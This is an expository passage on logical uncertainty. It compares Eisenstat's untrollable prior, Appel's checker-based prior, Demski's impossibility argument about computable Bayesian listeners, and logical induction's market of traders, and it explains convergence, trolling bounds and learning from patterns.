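If the list includes every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent in the strong sense. Each theorem has probability 1 once it is announced, and each refutable sentence has probability 0 once its negation is announced. The probabilities obey Boolean algebra at every stage and therefore in the limit. The limiting probabilities thus form a distribution over completions of PA. The bounds also hold in the limit, so an undecidable sentence such as PA's own consistency ends up strictly between 0 and 1. Even if the announcer doesn't use PA, the limit respects all of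 logic as long as he eventually asserts every truth of pure logic, whatever else he announces.

Because this limit is coherent with PA, it is not computable, even though the probabilities at each stage are. No program can compute N in general, since it could then compute the limit too. The reasoner therefore cannot always tell when its beliefs have settled, although they do settle.

### How much protection the bounds give

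Some readers of Demski's work objected that the bounds are very weak for most sentences. The weights in μ add up to 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a weight of 1/100 or more. For nearly all the others, the bounds would let a troll move the probability from below 1% to above 99%.

The troll can sometimes do this. In a modified version of the toy example, A and ¬A have weight 1/1000 each, and the rest is divided equally between two large families of sentences, the B's and the C's, with their negations. The troll announces that A implies each of the B's, which brings the probability of A down to about 0.4%. He then announces the B's, which restores it to 1/2. Finally, he announces that ¬A implies each of the C's, which raises it to about 99.6%, although nobody has proved anything that bears on A.

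But the troll cannot do this forever, because each wide swing uses up sentences that carry much more weight than A, and the total weight is limited. The convergence proof also bounds the number of wide swings in advance. If the same combinations survive within Φ at two stages, the probabilities of x at those stages differ by less than 2ε. The list of combinations can shrink fewer than 2^k times, so there can be fewer than 2^k swings wider than 2ε, whatever the troll does. If Φ has 300 members, 2^k is about 10⁹⁰, so the bound is too large to be useful in practice.

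One of these readers also found it unnatural to protect a few sentences better than the rest, because arithmetic is full of infinite families whose members seem essentially alike, such as the instances of an induction argument. Convergence does not remove this unevenness, because no μ can spread its weight evenly over an infinite family. Some members will always have much tighter bounds than others.

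The guarantees hold even if the theorems are not random draws from μ. Both proofs cover every propositionally consistent sequence of announcements, including one that an adversary chooses. The reasoner assumes that theorems are drawn from μ, which is false against a troll, and it never learns otherwise. After a thousand announcements of the form "if x then y", it still expects the next sentence to be an ordinary draw from μ.

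## What the prior cannot learn, and how logical induction compares

Suppose someone runs a slow computer program on the inputs 1 to 1000, and every output is 0, 1 or 2. Even without a proof that this will continue, most people would be fairly confident that the output on input 1001 is also below 3. Garrabrant and colleagues use a program like this to illustrate the patterns a good reasoner should pick up, but Eisenstat's reasoner learns almost nothing from the thousand runs.

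### Why the examples do not add up

In Boolean algebra, "the output on input 1000 is below 3" and "the output on input 1001 is below 3" are separate units. Learning the first sentence removes only the sentences that contradict it and leaves the weights in μ unchanged, so the second is about as likely to appear before its negation as it was at the start. μ also gives some weight to sentences that connect the two, such as "if the output on 1000 is below 3, so is the output on 1001". But it gives similar weight to "if the output on 1000 is below 3, the output on 1001 is not", so the effects roughly cancel.

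Adding a general law hardly helps. In the toy example of the previous section, let A be the law that every output is below 3, and let B₁ to B₁₀ be its first ten instances. Boolean algebra alone is not enough to derive the B's from A, so someone has to announce the ten implications. After that, A has probability 0.337 and B₁₀ has 0.663. If the program then runs successfully on the first nine inputs and the reasoner hears B₁ to B₉, the probability of A rises to 0.477 and that of B₁₀ to 0.727. These are exactly the values the reasoner would have if it had heard only "A implies B₁₀". The nine successes only reverse the drop in A's probability caused by the other nine implications, and further successes could not raise the probability of B₁₀ any higher. By comparison, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from repeated trials, gives the next success a probability of 10/11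 after nine successes and 1001/1002 after a thousand.

In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski called the prior "dumb" for this reason. The reasoner does not believe in hidden rules and assumes that if there is a law, "I will eventually observe that law directly." Demski also suspected that this weakness makes the prior computable, since announcements never shift its probabilities very much. That raised the question of whether a prior could learn from patterns and still be untrollable.

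### Appel's pool of checkers

Appel tried to build such a prior in 2018, in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*. The older prior, which drew programs that print lists of sentences, could learn from examples because it gave positive probability to an entire infinite list. A reasoner that had confirmed many items on a list would come to trust the rest. Appel argued that this feature makes it impossible to calculate probabilities within a known time, because a program that has not yet printed a sentence may still print it at any later time.

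Appel's alternative was to draw programs that judge lists. Such a checker reads a finite list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a fixed time. One possible checker tests for propositional consistency, and Eisenstat's prior is the special case that uses only this one. Another rejects any list that contains both "program t prints s" and "not s", which amounts to trusting t. For the program at the start of this section, a useful checker would reject any list that contains an output of 3 or more. The process builds a list as follows:

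1. Draw a checker at random. Add it to the pool if it runs in time and accepts the list so far.
2. Draw a sentence φ from μ. Run every checker in the pool on the list with φ added, and again with ¬φ added. Discard any checker that runs out of time or rejects both.
3. Some of the remaining checkers accept only φ, and others accept only ¬φ. Choose between φ and ¬φ at random, in proportion to the total weight of the checkers on each side. Add the chosen sentence to the list and discard the checkers that rejected it.
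4. Return to step 1.

Appel first considered choosing between φ and ¬φ by tossing a fair coin. But a large pool always contains checkers that fit the past and disagree about the next sentence, so a coin would get half of these cases wrong forever. With weights, checkers that follow a true rule survive every announcement, and as those that contradict it drop out, their total weight shrinks towards 0.

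Appel hoped that the resulting probabilities would be computable, that a reasoner could update them by Bayes' rule as with Eisenstat's prior, and that the reasoner would eventually learn every true rule that a checker can test in time. The post lists these claims under the heading "HANDWAVING" and does not prove them.

Appel also wanted to relax propositional consistency, to leave room for doubt about hard Boolean puzzles. Appel proposed a checker that rejects a list only if it contains φ, some other sentences, and the statement that those other sentences together imply ¬φ. This is quick to test, but Appel soon found a flaw. Suppose the list contains a, b, "if a then not φ" and "if b then φ". The checker accepts this list but must reject both φ and ¬φ as the next sentence, so step 2 discards it. As the process continues, it is nearly certain to reach such a dead end. The reasoner therefore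 becomes nearly certain that a rule that has always held will one day stop holding.

One possible repair was to let the process halt at a dead end and rescale the remaining probabilities. Appel later added that the rescaled probabilities could still be approximated in a known time, and promised a proof. A second problem remained, because the calculation depends on either φ or ¬φ appearing fairly soon, but a reasoner predicting a sequence may want to believe that neither will appear for an astronomically long time.

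### Four properties that conflict

Demski's 2020 argument suggests that the difficulty is more general. It concerns a listener who hears a speaker make one statement after another, and it has four assumptions:

- **Rich hypothesis space:** for any list of statements that a program can generate, the listener gives some probability to the speaker working through that list.
- **Belief in honesty:** given that the speaker claims X, the listener gives X probability 1.
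- **Minimal consistency:** the probabilities of X and ¬X add up to at most 1.
- **Computability:** a program can calculate the listener's probabilities.

Demski argues that no Bayesian listener can satisfy all four assumptions. By the first, the listener gives some probability to a speaker who lists the theorems of PA. If each hypothesis about the speaker is a program, then some particular order of the theorems has a positive prior probability q. After n announcements that fit this order, the order's probability is q divided by the prior probability of those n announcements. The divisor falls towards q as n grows, so the order's probability rises towards 1 and eventually exceeds 1/2.

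Let h be its value at that point. Every theorem is somewhere on the list, so the listener must assign probability at least h to the speaker eventually claiming it. By the honesty assumption, the theorem itself has probability at least h. By minimal consistency, every refutable sentence has probability at most 1 − h, which is below 1/2. A program that could calculate these probabilities could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

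This is surprising because the speaker may be easy to predict from one statement to the next, even though it is hard to know what the speaker will *eventually* say. Demski compares this to a friendship in which the next moment is always easy to anticipate, but neither friend can foresee that it will become a romance.

Eisenstat's prior avoids the conflict by giving up the rich hypothesis space. His reasoner gives probability 0 to a speaker who lists only theorems of PA, because such a speaker would never settle an undecidable sentence. Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and only sketches the proof. He also says that the result does not directly address trollability. It therefore does not rule out an untrollable prior that learns more than Eisenstat's but falls short of Demski's standard of richness.

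One commenter blamed the honesty assumption, because it covers everything the speaker will ever say. A listener could instead assume that the speaker's next thousand steps of statements are true, which is much easier to handle. Demski replied that this departs radically from the usual treatment of selected evidence, where observing X always implies X. He also found it unsatisfying, and possibly worrying for AI alignment, that such a listener could not conceive of perfect honesty. In the post itself, he argues that the listener's beliefs *conditional* on the speaker's honesty are uncomputable as long as she gives that honesty any positive probability, even if she is not sure of it.

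Another commenter thought honesty was irrelevant, since the problem comes from having to know now everything the speaker will say later. Demski answered that a Bayesian cannot hold a hypothesis and work out its consequences later, because everything the hypothesis implies has to affect her probabilities at once. He agreed, though, that as research the argument would be better presented as a negative result about adding richer learning to Eisenstat's prior.

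### Logical induction: beliefs as prices

Demski concluded that a computable reasoner with rich hypotheses has to be less strictly Bayesian and should use partial hypotheses, each covering only some sentences. Logical induction had worked this way since 2016, and *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* calls it "still the gold standard for logical uncertainty".

A logical inductor is a sequence of price lists, one for each day. The price of a sentence is its probability, and a share in the sentence is worth $1 if it is true and nothing otherwise. A deductive process releases theorems day by day. Traders use the prices so far to decide what to buy and sell, and they must compute their orders for day n in time polynomial in n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version of the 2016 paper, notes that this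 particular time limit is not crucial.

Traders' orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, no price would balance buying and selling for a sentence which states that its own price is below 50 cents. Traders would all buy it below 50 cents, when it is true, and all sell it at 50 cents or above, when it is false.

A trader's holdings on day n have one value for each way of marking sentences true or false that is propositionally consistent with the theorems released so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

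Gains on undecidable sentences also count toward exploiting the market. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B, and a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once the deductive process releases "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every remaining marking, so the shares are together worth at least $10. A trader who could repeat this forever would exploit the market.

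The proof that beliefs converge uses the same idea. If the price of x never settled, there would be some p and ε such that the price fell below p − ε and rose above p + ε infinitely often. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, earning at least 2ε each round and never risking more than the price of one share. A troll who kept pushing the price up and down would keep adding to this trader's profit. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price must converge. In the full proof, the trader buys and sells gradually to satisfy the continuity rule.

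Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding such prices. It lists all the efficient traders, limits each one's losses, and merges them into a single trader in which later ones count for less. On day n it searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the trader's total gain stays below $1. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

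### Learning before the proof arrives

Convergence alone is easy to achieve. A reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 and change it to 1 when a proof appears. Its beliefs would converge whatever order the theorems were proved in, but it would never anticipate a theorem before seeing a proof.

Logical inductors do learn to assign high prices to theorems before they are proved. If a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … in polynomial time, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If the price were below 1 − ε on infinitely many days, a trader could repeatedly buy at that price, wait for the proof and collect the profit. Suppose the program at the start of this section really does always print 0, 1 or 2. The sentence "the output on input n is below 3" is easy to write down, so its price on day n approaches 1, even if the program needs a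 million years to produce that output. The sum of the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also approaches 1, even while the inductor cannot determine which is true.

This guarantee has no deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to 0. They also prove that no computable function gives the time a given theorem's price will take to come within a given distance of 1. So logical induction guarantees nothing about input 1001 in particular. But an inductor must eventually learn the pattern, whereas Eisenstat's reasoner has no tendency to do so.

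If PA cannot prove the general law that every output is below 3, neither reasoner would become certain of it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method with coherent limiting beliefs can always become certain of a true general law by seeing its instances.

### Bounds, order and Bayes' rule

At any particular time, Eisenstat's prior gives stronger protection than a logical inductor. Its bounds hold after every announcement, whereas the standard logical inductor prices all but finitely many sentences at 0 on any given day, including infinitely many theorems. A Bayesian could never raise a probability from 0, but an inductor can raise a price from 0 because it calculates new prices every day.

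In the limit, both reasoners assign undecidable sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a floor for logical inductors that depends on the sentence's complexity. If the axioms do not refute φ, its limiting price is at least C·2^−κ(φ), where C is a positive constant and κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. If the axioms do not prove φ, its limiting price is at most 1 − C·2^−κ(φ). A sentence with a billion symbols in a simple repeating pattern has a short program, so its floor is much higher than under a μ that picks symbols one at a time.

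Another theorem applies to any set of sentences, even an infinite one, that a program can list and that is jointly consistent with the axioms. The limiting prices of these sentences all stay at or above a single ε > 0. Applying this to longer and longer conjunctions of the axioms of set theory gives a positive probability that all of them hold at once. In the toy model of Eisenstat's prior, by contrast, infinitely many unconnected sentences with even odds have probability 0 of all being true.

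Eisenstat's prior handles more orders of announcement than logical induction does. *An Untrollable Mathematician* proves convergence for every propositionally consistent sequence, whether or not a program could generate it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every *computable* deductive process. Their result still covers a troll program that checks the latest prices before choosing each theorem. The pricing algorithm needs only the theorems released so far, so the troll and the algorithm together form one computable process.

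The limit of Eisenstat's prior does not depend on the order of the theorems. The proof of convergence for logical inductors compares prices on different days within a single market, so it does not rule out that two markets receiving the same theorems in different orders settle on different prices for an undecidable sentence.

Eisenstat's reasoner learns by applying Bayes' rule to a fixed prior, but a logical inductor does not. One can still define the conditional price of A given B as the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, although early on this ratio can exceed 1. In a hypothetical example from Garrabrant and colleagues, "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 and B costs 1 cent, which would make A 1,200% likely given B. They therefore cap the ratio at 1 and prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus B.

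A logical inductor also works without conditioning on the announcement of a theorem, the step that protects Eisenstat's reasoner. It receives only the theorem, with no information about who chose it or why. Demski argues that in the Monty Hall problem it could learn only that there is a goat behind door 3 and would still come to react correctly over many rounds, since otherwise a trader could exploit it. He admits that one could describe the traders as implicitly conditioning on the announcement, but he thinks this stretches the idea too far.
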